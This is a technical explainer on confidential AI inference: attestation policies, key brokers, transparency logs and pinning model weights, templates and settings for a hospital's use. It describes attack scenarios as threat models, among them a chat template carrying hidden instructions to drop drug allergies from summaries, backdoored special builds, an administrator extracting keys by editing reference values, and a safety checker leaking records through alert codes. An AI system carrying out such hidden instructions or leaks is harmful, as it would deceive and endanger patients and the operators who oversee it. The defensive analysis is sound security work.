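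In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would also run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the Google machines in the fleet. If devices check this ledger, an attacker can't impersonate a server with a signing key extracted from a chip outside the fleet. According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026), Google and Apple also developed an open-source version of the host software. This lets outsiders review the cloud's own layer, which a customer such as a hospital usually can't inspect. Apple said at the time of the announcement that it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

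For WhatsApp, Cloudflare signs and timestamps each entry and assigns it an epoch number. The October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a separate namespace for each kind of software, with different expiry times. Entries for the base VM image, which Meta updates weekly, last for weeks, and entries for models last for months. Meta also publishes a revocation list every three hours, and each signature on it expires after 24 hours. A host that withholds the newest list can hide a revocation for at most a day.

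A footnote in the same document says that the log isn't a Merkle tree. Hess and colleagues had already identified the consequence. Cloudflare's epochs had no cryptographic link to one another, so Cloudflare could give one researcher a certain hash for an epoch and later give another researcher a different hash for the same epoch. To discover this, the two would have to compare every epoch individually. The auditors suggested including the previous digest in each new one:

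new digest = SHA-256(old digest, new entry)

Two researchers whose latest digests matched would then know that their whole histories matched. Meta answered that an attack would require two separate companies to collaborate, and that future versions would rely less on trust in a third party. In the meantime, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026), users can turn on reports that record the attestation data, Cloudflare's signature and the epoch number for their own requests, then export them for comparison.

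The launch endorsements that Google Cloud's ordinary customers use are harder to compare in this way, because they are in a storage bucket and Google's guide doesn't include a log check. Google's public registry of TDX host machines, which gives a machine's location and the date Google last provisioned its certificates, is also in a bucket. Project Oak, by contrast, uses Sigstore's Rekor log. Meta builds its VM firmware from a modified version of Oak's, so part of WhatsApp's service is based on public source code.

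The IETF's SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) working group is developing a common design for such logs. A software maker signs a statement about a release and submits it to a transparency service, which checks the statement against its registration rules, logs it and returns a receipt. The receipt contains an inclusion proof and the service's signature, so a verifier can check it offline. The group's architecture document was still an Internet-Draft in October 2025. If the company, the cloud provider and NVIDIA all adopted the common format, the hospital could check their receipts with one program.

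### Accepted values inside an open-source client

An operator can also put the accepted values in the client. The journal app solstone does this for a service that runs its AI model on confidential machines in Azure (jer and extro, 2026, *confidential processing*). The app's open-source code contains the expected measurements, so its maker can't change what the app accepts without releasing a new version, and anyone can compare the new source code with the old.

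This is simpler than using a log and suits a small service with one client and few releases. The app fetches nothing during the check, so it doesn't depend on a log server that could fail or show it a false tree. The values can also come from outside the project, because anyone can rebuild the image from its public recipe and pinned inputs and recompute the measurements it determines.

The main drawback is slow updates. In November 2026, solstone introduced an image that fixed two security flaws, one in the kernel and one in the model server. The old image had to keep running while users updated their apps, and even an up-to-date app could connect to it. With WhatsApp's design, Meta could have revoked the old image within hours without changing the app, although it would still have needed enough new servers to replace the old ones.

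Compiling the values into the app also moves the problem of special builds to the client, because the maker could give one user a copy that accepts a different server. The public source code would help only if the user built the app from it or compared the installed copy with a trusted build. Apple's and Meta's systems have the same weakness, since each company supplies the software that checks its own log. The hospital can avoid it by writing its own client or having an independent party build one.

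jer and extro plan an append-only log outside the company's control but haven't set a date. At present, the company controls every key that signs its public records. Nobody outside the company has yet rebuilt the image or audited the design.

### Evidence that arrives after the data

A log lets people discover a bad release, but usually after the release has handled someone's data. When an image contains a security fix that another company hasn't announced yet, Meta may delay giving the image to researchers, typically for up to 90 days. With weekly releases, about 12 newer images could replace it in that time. The hash is public from the start, but researchers can't tell from it what the software does. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta commit to a maximum delay, and that an independent reviewer examine any image Meta has to withhold for longer.

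Someone also has to inspect the logged releases. Hess and colleagues called for public tools that automatically collect, check and archive each release, because an old log entry is of little use if the software it refers to is gone. Volunteers have missed serious flaws in published images even after reading them. The WhatsApp images are harder to judge because outsiders can't rebuild them from public source code. For models and prompts, a researcher can see that something changed but not what.

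The operators reply that public logs preserve the evidence. Apple can't remove a release from its log without being detected, so a researcher may still find the backdoor months later. Miller (2026) also points out in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that public logs let people check afterwards what was running on a particular day. An operator that wants to stay in business would be risking its reputation to get one customer's data.

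Apple and Meta strengthen this deterrent by hiding users' identities from the machines that route requests. If the operator can't tell which request comes from its target, it has to put the malicious release on many servers, where more people may notice it. Hess and colleagues found that Meta could also have identified users by giving each one a different encryption key, a flaw that Meta then fixed. Apple prevents this by logging the keys it advertises, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*.

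The argument is weaker for the hospital. The company knows which server the hospital uses, so it can target the hospital alone. The log entry would be the only public trace, and the company could disguise the backdoor as an ordinary bug. A government that forces the company to cooperate, or an intruder who expects to be gone before anyone investigates, has less reason to fear discovery.

The hospital can make the log more useful by waiting before it accepts a release. Its policy could require that the entry has been public for, say, seven days and that an independent reviewer has signed a statement about it in the same log. The company would have to give the reviewer the software immediately, even if it delays wider publication. For urgent security fixes, the reviewer could approve a shorter wait. The hospital should also have someone monitor every entry under the company's name, including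 builds the company never mentioned, since one may be a special build for another customer.

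## Writing the policy and releasing keys under it

The hospital now has launch measurements, manifests and minimum versions for each layer of the server. A program called a policy engine has to apply them every time a server requests a key, often without human supervision. It takes the machine's verified claims, the reference values and a file of rules, and returns a decision. The rules may fill only a page, but a mistake in them can release a key to the wrong machine without causing an error.

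### A rule in Rego

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine, and Rego is its language. In this short example, `input` holds the machine's claims and `data` holds the hospital's reference values:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.measurement in data.approved_measurements
    input.debug == false
    input.microcode >= 86
}
```

The number 86 is the minimum microcode version for AMD's Genoa processors under bulletin SB-3027. The first line makes refusal the default, so the engine refuses any machine that no rule accepts. Styra, the company that created OPA, explains that Rego combines the lines within a rule with AND and combines rules that share a name with OR.

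Refusal by default also covers missing claims, if the author words the rule carefully. When the evidence has no debug claim, `input.debug == false` has no value and the rule fails. But `not input.debug` would succeed, because Rego's `not` is true when the claim is missing.

### Trustee's two policies

Confidential Containers is an open-source project for running containers in confidential VMs, and Trustee is its verifier and key broker. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, Trustee has three services: the key broker service receives requests and releases secrets, the attestation service checks the evidence, and the reference value provider service stores the expected values.

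According to Confidential Containers' *Policies*, Trustee divides the decision between two Rego policies. The attestation policy compares the machine's claims with the reference values and produces a token that rates the machine. The resource policy uses this token and the path of the requested secret to determine whether the machine may have that secret. A server could therefore pass the attestation policy and still get only some of the hospital's keys.

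The token scores different parts of the machine separately. In an example from Red Hat's *7.13. 配置信任值、策略和 secret*, the executables score starts at 33, hardware at 97 and configuration at 36. On the IETF scale that Trustee uses, scores from 2 to 31 are affirming, those from 32 to 95 are warnings, and those from 96 up mean the relying party shouldn't trust the component. The executables score drops to 3 only if the launch measurement is on the list of reference values. Separate scores help the hospital's staff tell whether old firmware or an unknown image caused a refusal.

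These numbers have to match across the two policies. A sample resource policy from Confidential Containers requires an executables score of exactly 2. If the hospital combined it with Red Hat's example, which gives a good machine a 3, the broker would refuse every machine. The sample also checks only the processor's entry in the token. Red Hat's version of Trustee has a separate attestation policy for the GPU, so the hospital's resource policy must require a good result for both the processor and the GPU.

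Trustee's default resource policy refuses requests without genuine hardware evidence, but it accepts any real confidential VM, whatever software the VM runs. An attacker could therefore rent one and ask for the key. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* describes a "Permissive" profile for testing, which allows all requests, and a "Restricted" profile for production. In both, the list of reference values is empty until someone fills it.

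### Settings that the host supplies

A third policy runs inside the guest. Kubernetes, the software that usually manages containers, lets an administrator open a command line in a running container. In a confidential container, that administrator may work for the cloud provider. The guest therefore contains an agent that accepts only the requests its policy permits. kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), an account by a cloud operator that uses Trustee, recommends refusing requests to run commands, read the container's output or attach the host's storage. The agent must also refuse requests to replace its policy, or the host could install a looser one and then run a command.

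The host delivers the agent policy at launch in a file called initdata, and the hardware reports the file's hash. AMD machines report the hash in a field called HOSTDATA and Intel machines in one called MRCONFIGID, both separate from the launch measurement. An appraisal policy that checks only the launch measurement would therefore miss an administrator's edit to the file, although kvant says that such an edit changes the launch measurement and so causes Trustee to withhold the secrets. Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, checks the separate field against a list of permitted initdata files before it gives a container a certificate.

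### Intel's appraisal engine and Veraison

In a developer guide, Intel (2024) describes an appraisal engine that relying parties can run themselves. Its policies are signed lists of fields and accepted values. One covers the platform's patch level, and another covers the enclave or VM. The engine gives each part of the evidence a result, and then an overall result:

| Overall result | Meaning |
|---|---|
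| 1 | Every part passed |
| 0 | At least one part failed |
| −1 | At least one part had no policy, and everything else passed |

A program should accept only 1. Many programming languages treat any nonzero number as true, so a careless check would also accept −1.

The hospital should also supply its own platform policy. If it doesn't, the engine looks for one on the cache server that provides Intel's certificates, and uses a strict built-in policy only if it finds none. In a public cloud, the provider typically runs the cache server and so could decide how out of date its own servers may be.

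The signature doesn't solve this, because each policy file contains the public key used to check its signature. Anyone can therefore sign a lax policy with their own key and produce a valid file. Intel provides functions that compare the policies used with the ones the relying party expected, or check their signing keys against a list. The hospital has to call one of these functions after every appraisal that it didn't run in a protected environment.

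Trustee and the open-source verifier Veraison handle different hardware through plugins, which read the evidence before any policy runs. In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out that these plugins process data an attacker may have written, and that a flaw in one can compromise the results for every platform. Even a correct Rego policy can reach the wrong result if the plugin gives it false claims. They instead run the platform-specific verification code in a sandbox and put the code's hash in the result, so a policy can accept or refuse that code like any other measurement. This added less than 3 milliseconds for AMD evidence when the host accelerated the cryptography.

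### Intel's seven-month grace period

Intel publishes a sample policy for Intel Trust Authority, its online verification service, that gives cloud providers time to install updates. One condition is that the platform's TCB status is current, which here includes the three statuses that call for software protections or a settings change. The other is that its TCB date, the date of the patch level it meets, is less than seven months old. With shorter names, the final rules are:

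```
accept if { status_is_current }
accept if { date_within_seven_months }
```

According to a comment in Intel's code, both conditions must be true, but in Rego either one is enough because the two rules have the same name. To require both, the author would have to put them inside one pair of braces.

| Platform | TCB status | Age of TCB date | If either suffices | If both must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
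| A | UpToDate | 1 month | Accepted | Accepted |
| B | OutOfDate | 5 months | Accepted | Refused |
| C | UpToDate | 9 months | Accepted | Refused |

Both readings give the same result for platform A, so testing the policy on one well-patched server wouldn't reveal the contradiction. A hospital that believed the comment would send patient records to platform B while thinking it was refusing that platform.

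The code is probably right and the comment wrong. According to Intel's description above the code, the policy fails only when the platform is out of date and its seven months have passed, and the two rules implement this. Requiring a platform both to be up to date and to pass the date test would remove the grace period, because every out-of-date platform would fail. The date test would then exclude only patched machines like C.

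Such machines are common, because Intel's latest patches can be many months old. A sample token in Intel's *Attestation Policies V2* (2024), issued on 8 April 2024, has the status UpToDate and a TCB date of 9 August 2023, so the seven months had ended on 9 March. Intel's appraisal engine has a similar setting, with a sample value of 120 days, and its guide includes no exception for platforms that are up to date.

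Intel Trust Authority combines all the true-or-false rules in a policy unless the policy contains a rule named `match`. The two conditions here are such rules, so the hospital should define `match` and test the policy on the service itself.

Even with the comment corrected, the policy has two weaknesses. The date rule never looks at the status, so it would accept a platform with a recent date and the status Revoked, if the service let one get that far. The seven months also start from the date of the platform's old patch level, not from the day Intel disclosed the flaw. If the old level was six months old on that day, the provider gets one month to install the update. If it was eight months old, the provider gets none. This version fixes both problems:

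```
default match := false

match if { status in accepted_statuses }

match if {
    status == "OutOfDate"
    now < deadline
}
```

The hospital sets the deadline for each recovery event, counting from public disclosure, and puts only statuses it has reviewed in the accepted set.

### Tests before the policy goes live

Rego's `with` keyword lets a test replace the real input with an invented machine. The grace-period example suggests most of the tests this policy needs:

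| Invented machine | Expected result | Mistake the test can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Good machine with a recent TCB date | Accept | The policy refuses everything |
| Good machine with a nine-month-old TCB date | Accept | The date rule applies to patched platforms |
| OutOfDate, one day before the deadline | Accept | There is no working grace period |
| OutOfDate, one day after the deadline | Refuse | The grace period never ends |
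| Revoked or an unknown status, with a recent date | Refuse | The date rule ignores the status |
| Status missing | Refuse | A missing claim counts as good |
| Good machine with one changed digit in its launch measurement | Refuse | The measurement rule doesn't affect the final decision |
| Good processor with a GPU mismatch | Refuse | The policy checks only the processor |

Each refusal test should change only one thing about a good machine. If a test machine has both a wrong measurement and an old status, the status rule can refuse it even when the measurement rule is broken. The dates should also be relative to the day of the test, or a test that passes today will fail next month.

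Published samples need the same tests. In one of Intel's examples, a GPU passes only if its measurements don't match and the number of mismatches is zero, which no healthy GPU can satisfy. Another puts claim names in quotation marks, so the engine compares the name itself with the expected value. Intel's *Attestation policies* (2024), which covers the older format, includes a policy that requires the TCB status "OK", which isn't among the statuses Intel lists.

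All three samples refuse good machines, so a user would notice immediately. A policy that accepts too much causes no outage, and only a test with a bad machine will expose it. The guide to Intel's appraisal engine has samples that accept too much. It advises limiting how far out of date a platform may be, but its example of a grace period for expired certificates accepts the status OutOfDate with no such limit.

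The program that reads the verifier's result needs testing too. Intel Trust Authority normally issues a signed token even when a policy fails, and lists the policies that matched and those that didn't. In the sample token, two policies failed and the GPU had a mismatch. A program that checked only Intel's signature would have accepted it. Setting the PolicyMustMatch option prevents this.

Whoever requests the token can also name the policies to apply, and these replace the ones linked to the account. If the company's server requests its own token, it could name a lax policy or, if the account has no linked policies, name none. The hospital should look for its own policy's identifier and hash in the list of matches, because the list of failures can be empty even when that policy was never applied.

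### A key release from start to finish

Suppose the hospital wants the server to summarise an archive of old records overnight. It encrypts the archive with a random data key and uploads the result to the cloud. It gives the data key to its broker, along with the policy. The release then works as follows:

1. The server starts and creates a new pair of keys in its protected memory. The private key never leaves that memory.
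2. The server contacts the broker, which replies with a fresh random number.
3. The server hashes the random number together with its new public key, puts the hash in the part of the attestation report that it can fill, and obtains the signed report.
4. The broker checks the report's signature, recalculates the hash, and appraises the measurements and versions.
5. If the policy allows the release, the broker encrypts the data key with the server's public key. This is called wrapping.
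6. The server unwraps the data key and decrypts the archive in its protected memory.

The hash in step 3 ties the public key to the machine:

report data = H(random number ‖ public key)

If the host substitutes its own public key in transit, the broker computes a different hash. The host can copy the wrapped key, but it doesn't have the private key to open it.

An ordinary encrypted connection wouldn't always be enough to protect the key. kvant warns that a web gateway on the host may decrypt traffic before passing it to the confidential VM, so anyone with access to the host could read it. The wrapped key stays unreadable on the host even if the gateway decrypts the traffic.

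A model developer can protect its weights in the same way, but may need to check more than the launch measurement. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes its version of Kubernetes, in which one confidential VM runs many containers that start after launch. These containers all have the same launch measurement, so any of them could ask for a key intended for another. Confidential AI's broker therefore also requires proof of the container image and its command-line arguments. The arguments matter because one of them could, for example, make an approved inference server write every prompt to a log.

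The policy controls only the release of the data key, so tightening the policy won't take the key back from a server that already has it. If the hospital later finds that the server was unsafe, it has to re-encrypt the archive with a new key and treat anything the server has already decrypted as exposed.

### Conditions in four key-release services

The large clouds offer their own key-release services. They differ in what a customer can require before the service releases or uses a key.

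| Service | Form of the condition | What it can test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | Rego policy | Any claim in the token, the path of the secret, and launch settings | The customer has to run it and supply the reference values |
| Azure Secure Key Release | List of claims and required values, joined by "all of" or "any of" | Claims in a token from a named attestation service | Tests only for equality |
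| AWS Key Management Service (KMS) | Conditions in an access policy | Exact register values and the caller's AWS identity | Can't require a minimum firmware version |
| Google Confidential Space | Logical expression over the claims in Google's token | Container digest or signer, debugging status, and the caller's project | Can't test anything the token leaves out |

Suppose the hospital wants to require microcode version 86 or higher. In Trustee, this takes one line. In Azure, the key's release policy can't make the comparison, but the attestation service has its own policy, whose rules can add claims to the token. In one of Microsoft's examples, a rule reads the boot log and adds a claim about disk encryption. The hospital could write a similar rule that adds a claim when the microcode is new enough, and make the key's policy require that claim, but it would then have two policies to protect.

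On AWS Nitro Enclaves, the evidence contains no microcode version, so the hospital can only pin register values and must rely on AWS to patch the platform. Google's expressions are flexible, but they can test only the claims that Google chooses to include in the token.

The services also return secrets differently. Trustee, Azure and AWS encrypt the response to a key tied to the evidence. In Confidential Space, the workload usually exchanges its attestation token for a short-lived Google credential, then calls the key service with it. Anyone who stole the credential could use it until it expired.

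Neither the AWS nor the Google condition directly covers an NVIDIA GPU's manifest results. The IETF Internet-Draft *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026) defines a combined result for an Intel confidential VM and its NVIDIA GPUs in Azure, so a relying party could check both together.

For the hospital, who runs the key service matters more than the form of the condition. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run both the machines and the key services. A hospital that wants to keep the cloud provider out should run its own broker or use one it can check.

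### How a policy editor can obtain the key

Suppose an administrator can edit the broker's reference values but has no permission to read the data key. The administrator could:

1. Build a VM image that requests the key and displays it.
2. Calculate the image's launch measurement and add it to the reference values.
3. Start the image on a genuine, fully patched confidential machine.
4. Copy the key from the screen and remove the measurement from the list.

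The evidence is genuine, the measurement is on the list, the broker wraps the key correctly, and nobody has broken any encryption. The hospital should therefore count everyone who can change the attestation policy, the resource policy, the reference values or the broker's software as able to read the key.

In Red Hat's version of Trustee, an administrator can edit each policy or the reference values with a single command, and new reference values take effect within minutes, without a restart. In the upstream project, anyone with the broker's administrative key can install a built-in policy that allows every request.

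Routine maintenance gives people the same power. enclaive's *Renew Attestation Policy After Measurement Mismatch* describes a script that, after a mismatch, replaces the expected measurement for every VM with the same provider, size and image. enclaive tells users to confirm first that the new measurement is legitimate, for example that it comes from a known firmware update. An employee under pressure to end an outage may skip this step and approve a change that attestation was supposed to catch.

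### Signatures, approvers, logs and an attested broker

The hospital can require a signature on every policy change. Open Policy Agent packages its rules and data in a bundle, and its *CLI Reference* shows how to sign a bundle and verify it with a public key. The bundle should include the reference values, since an attacker who can edit those doesn't need to change the rules. It also needs a version number, and the broker must refuse any bundle older than the one it has.

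If a policy needs only one signature, one person can still get access to the key. The broker can require signatures from two people who keep their signing keys separately. The broker has to check both signatures, because an administrator could bypass a rule that exists only in an approval form. Each approver should also obtain the new measurement independently, for example from a separate rebuild, because the second signature adds little if both people approve the same hash from the same email.

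For emergencies, the hospital could let one person remove a reference value but require two people to add one. A mistaken or malicious removal can stop the service but can't release the key to a new image.

A change log helps the hospital detect misuse that these controls miss. It should record every policy change and every key release, with the hash of the policy that applied at the time. Intel Trust Authority already puts this hash in its tokens. If the log showed only the current policy, an administrator could hide a change by adding a measurement and removing it two minutes later. The log has to be one that the broker's administrators can't edit, such as a transparency log.

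All of these controls depend on the broker's software. Someone who controls the broker's host could replace the program that checks signatures or read the keys from memory. Confidential AI therefore runs its broker in a confidential VM, and kvant runs Trustee on IBM LinuxONE, a mainframe platform with its own form of protected VM. Protected memory doesn't stop an administrator who legitimately holds the key for changing policies from changing them. kvant calls its setup "close to unbreakable" but doesn't explain who can change its Trustee policies.

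The hospital can combine an attested broker with two approvers. It puts both approvers' public keys in the broker's measured image and checks the broker's evidence before giving it the data key. An administrator can't replace the approvers' keys without changing the measurement. Ordinary policy updates need two signatures but leave the measurement unchanged, so the hospital doesn't have to resend the data key after each update.

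The broker then needs a reference value of its own, and its software needs pinning like any other. NVIDIA warns that the setup file for Trustee version 0.21.0 downloads whatever container images are labeled "latest", even if the user has chosen that release. NVIDIA lists the digests to use instead. The hospital can't use the broker to verify itself, so someone has to check the broker's evidence with a separate verifier, on a computer that the hospital controls.

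## Choosing which weights, inference code and settings may run

Even when a launch measurement matches exactly, the hospital may not know which model will process its records. The company's image contains a program that loads a model, but the weights, the numbers set during training, usually arrive later from separate storage. The program's behavior also depends on its startup settings. The hospital's policy therefore has to cover the weights and settings as well as the VM.

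### One image for many models

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, recommends keeping the weights separate from the protected program. The program is a generic loader that decrypts whatever weights and architecture (the layout of the model's calculations) it receives, then runs the model. It can't contain the owner's secrets, because anyone with a copy of the program image could extract them. One loader can serve many models and rarely has to change, which keeps the allow-list short, but the launch measurement is the same for all of those models.

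The hospital may have tested one model's summaries on a thousand old records. If the company later loads a smaller, cheaper model that makes more mistakes, the launch measurement won't reveal the change.

Settings can do as much damage. A launch argument can turn on prompt logging or open an administrative route, a web address through which an operator changes the running server. SGLang, an open-source inference engine, has such a route for updating weights, and Miller reports that it can execute incoming data as code. The route should require a password, but NEAR AI's settings had never included one when attackers exploited the route in November 2026.

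### Files and settings to pin

| Item | What a change could do | Rule in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Replace the model the hospital tested | Exact hash of every file |
| Tokenizer, which converts text into numbers | Alter what the model reads | Exact hash, in the same list as the weights |
| Chat template, which arranges messages into one prompt | Add hidden instructions to every request | Exact hash, in the same list as the weights |
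| Inference engine image | Copy records to another machine | Exact digest |
| Launch arguments | Log prompts, load another model or open an administrative route | Exact list, with no additions |
| Environment variables | Turn on debugging or load extra code | Named variables with permitted values, and no others |
| Adapters, small add-on sets of weights | Change the model's behaviour for some or all requests | Exact hash of each one |
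| Routes that replace weights or adapters | Undo the other checks after startup | Off, or limited to approved files |

The chat template is easy to overlook because it is much smaller than the weights. A template could include an instruction to leave drug allergies out of every summary without changing the hash of any weight file.

Forbidding specific environment variables isn't enough. On Linux, the variable `LD_PRELOAD` loads a chosen library into a program as it starts, so an approved engine could run unapproved code. A policy that blocked only the dangerous variables known today would miss any that the engine's developers add later.

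Some settings have to vary between servers. Suppose the company needs four different limits on prompt length, three on simultaneous requests and two on GPU memory. If the hospital pins a hash of the whole settings file, it has to approve 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 hashes. The company could instead put a small launcher in the measured image that starts the engine only if every setting is within its permitted range. The hospital's auditor reads the launcher's rules once, and the launch measurement then covers them. Passwords differ on every server, so the launcher should receive them after attestation and stop if one is missing.

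Phala's *Private Inference* describes a client that can pin accepted hashes of a service's compose file, which lists the containers to run and usually their arguments and environment variables. Someone still has to read the file and decide whether its settings are safe.

### Four ways to bind the weights

| Method | What the hospital pins | When the model changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
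| Hash of a file manifest | The manifest's hash | The hospital adds a hash | The server has to read a whole file before it can use any of it |
| Read-only disk with a hash tree | The tree's root hash | The hospital adds a root hash | A trivial change, such as a file's date, alters the root |
| Signed model manifest | The signer's public key | The hospital does nothing | The signer can approve another model, and old ones still pass |
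| Decryption key for named weights | Nothing, because the weights' owner controls the key | The owner encrypts the new model with a new key | The user may not learn which model is running |

A file manifest lists the name, size and hash of every file in the model's folder. The launcher hashes the files, compares them with the list, and reports one hash that covers everything:

model hash = H(name₁, size₁, H(file₁), name₂, size₂, H(file₂), …)

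The names have to be in the list to prevent the renaming trick that WhatsApp's auditors found. The launcher should also refuse any file that isn't listed.

With a signed manifest, the developer can release new weights without anyone changing the image or the policy. This again relies on signer identity, so the manifest needs a version number and the launcher has to refuse versions below a minimum. If the launcher also reports the manifest's hash, the hospital can see which model it got.

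The fourth method protects the weights' owner. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a protected machine that can download the encrypted model and receive its key only after mutual attestation. The owner should use a different key for each model, because releasing a shared key would unlock every model at once. To protect the user, the launcher should hash the weights after decrypting them, since with some common ciphers an attacker can prepare one encrypted file that decrypts to different contents under two keys.

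The model hash then has to get into the signed evidence. On TDX, the launcher can extend RTMR3 with it before starting the engine. AMD's hardware has no such register, so the launcher can use the part of the report that the guest fills:

report data = H(random number ‖ public key ‖ model hash ‖ settings hash)

This works only if the hospital has approved the launcher and no other program in the VM can request reports. Otherwise, the inference engine could request a report containing the hash of a model it isn't running. On both platforms, the evidence describes the model at the time of loading. If an operator later replaces the weights through an administrative route, the old evidence will still identify the original model.

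The hospital should ask for an exact manifest hash, reported by a measured launcher, and for an image with those routes disabled. A signed manifest is enough for the model's developer, who controls the signing key.

### How long it takes to hash 500 GB

Suppose a model takes up 500 GB and the storage delivers 2 GB per second. If the processor can hash at that speed, reading and hashing the files once takes 500 / 2 = 250 seconds, a little over four minutes. A server that hashes all the files and then reads them again to load them needs 500 seconds. With a network disk that delivers 0.5 GB per second, each read takes almost 17 minutes.

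Reading the files twice is also unsafe. The host controls the disk, so it could supply the approved weights for hashing and different ones for loading. The server has to load the same bytes it hashed. With a single hash over the whole model, it would have to hold all 500 GB in protected memory. If the manifest instead lists a hash for each of 100 files of 5 GB, the server can read one file into protected memory, check its hash and send it to the GPUs before reading the next. This takes one pass, and several processor cores can hash different files at the same time.

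A hash tree divides the model much further. With blocks of 4,096 bytes, the model has about 122 million blocks. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit in one block, and the tree needs four levels above the data:

122,070,313 → 953,675 → 7,451 → 59 → 1

These extra blocks take about 3.9 GB, less than 1% of the model's size. The kernel also checks any block it rereads from the disk, so the host can't switch the contents between reads.

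An engine that loads every weight at startup must still hash all 500 GB, but the tree lets it spread the hashing across the loading time. The saving is larger when a server needs only part of the model. If eight servers each load an eighth, each one reads and checks 62.5 GB in about 31 seconds. With one hash over the whole model, each would have to read all 500 GB.

### When the owner's policy conflicts with the user's

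The weights' owner wants to know which code may hold the model, and the user wants to know which model and code will receive the data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting the weights and protecting the data as independent goals, so a confidential service may do either or both. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives the model owner control over approved measurements and the conditions for releasing the key. The data owner controls who may call the service, where data may go, and what the service logs and keeps.

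The two policies can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose a developer wants to keep its model's architecture secret. The source code of its inference engine would reveal the architecture, so the developer ships the engine without source code and releases the weights only to that build. But the hospital accepts only engines that an independent auditor has read and rebuilt from source.

| Engine | Developer's policy | Hospital's policy |
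|---|---|---|
| The developer's closed engine | Accepted | Refused, because no outsider has read it |
| An open-source engine with a route for exporting weights | Refused, because the weights could leak | Accepted, if the route can't expose records |
| An open-source loader that receives the architecture as encrypted data | Accepted | Accepted |

If only the first two engines exist, the service can't start, although neither policy contains a mistake.

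The third engine follows Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, in which every party should be able to audit the loader's source code. The design also allows a "shared-source" arrangement, in which the model owner and the service provider own the code together. The hospital couldn't read the code then, so it would have to trust the two owners. Even with an open-source loader, if a new architecture needs its own GPU programs, the encrypted data includes code that no outsider has read. The loader has to prevent that code from doing anything except returning an answer.

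NVIDIA has a reference design for running a developer's model on the customer's premises while the developer keeps the weights and source code secret. The hospital could compensate for the secret code by blocking network traffic to everything except its own systems, which would leave a malicious engine few ways to send records out. This doesn't help when another company runs the server, because that company controls the network.

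Secret weights are less of a problem than secret code because the developer can publish a hash of the weights without revealing them. The hospital can then confirm that it is still using the model it tested.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's designs

In Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, most of the inference server is outside the trusted part, where engineers can change it often. A small loader in a separate VM decrypts the data and passes it to the AI chip. The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which checks that several engineers have reviewed the code. A keyserver releases the decryption keys after checking the loader's attestation.

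This protects Anthropic's weights, because an intruder who takes over the untrusted part still can't read them. It gives less protection to a user who wants to keep prompts from Anthropic, because Anthropic signs the programs and a separate API server also decrypts each prompt before passing it on. Anthropic says it is exploring keyservers run by other parties, who would validate the trusted code themselves. For now, it also relies on its compute providers for physical security and the hypervisor, because methods for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established.

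Anthropic calls this an early sketch of its research. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open design for confidential inference, criticises Anthropic's white paper for offering no implementation that others could deploy. It also finds Google's Private AI Compute hard to verify, because Google has published neither the source code nor a binary to inspect.

For models that would be dangerous if stolen, the owner may want a policy that denies access even to its own staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report's recommendation to generate and store the key to the weights inside the protected environment. They also suggest keeping the key service offline except when an approved server has to load the model.

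OpenAI began testing a feature called Private Inference with a small group of customers in November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes isolated hardware that can attest its state and should prevent even OpenAI's engineers from reading the data. The feature is at the alpha stage, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). Neither account explains whether customers can pin a particular model or inference engine.

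Both companies also want safety checks to work on private data, so the user has more code to approve. Anthropic may require a safety classifier's signature before the loader runs a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, speaking for OpenAI, argues that confidential computing and attestation can improve safety and privacy together.

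The hospital would have to pin the checking program and limit what it can send. An alert with 16 possible categories and 4 severities could take 64 values, so it could carry 6 bits. A malicious checker could leak part of a record through a long series of alerts.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a standard for owners whose weights leave their own servers. The weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets conditions the model's builder has signed. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said that "WCM protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The builder can also withdraw access later if those conditions change.

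The public demonstration runs the key broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, without confidential hardware, and uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the test suite pass, but they use invented certificate roots and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Passing them therefore shows that the reference code follows its own rules, but a builder still has to test the machines it plans to use.

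OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Azure and Google Cloud. It also says that two independent builds of its software development kit gave identical output across 5,948 files. Even on real hardware, the broker would accept a report signed with an extracted key, the same weakness as with AMD's Milan chips.

The manifest contains the builder's conditions, so the hospital would still need its own policy. The builder might accept any engine that keeps the weights safe, including one that logs prompts.

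### Runtime records in TRACE

TRACE is a specification for evidence of what an AI agent did while running. OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation took over its governance in August 2026. *TRACE v0.1* (2026), a developer preview, defines a single signed record that combines results from several existing standards.

| Part of the sample record | Contents | What the hospital could check |
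|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, name, version and a digest of the weights | That the digest belongs to the model it tested |
| Runtime | Hardware platform and launch measurement | That the measurement is on its allow-list |
| Policy | Hash of the rules and whether the system enforced them | That its own rules applied |
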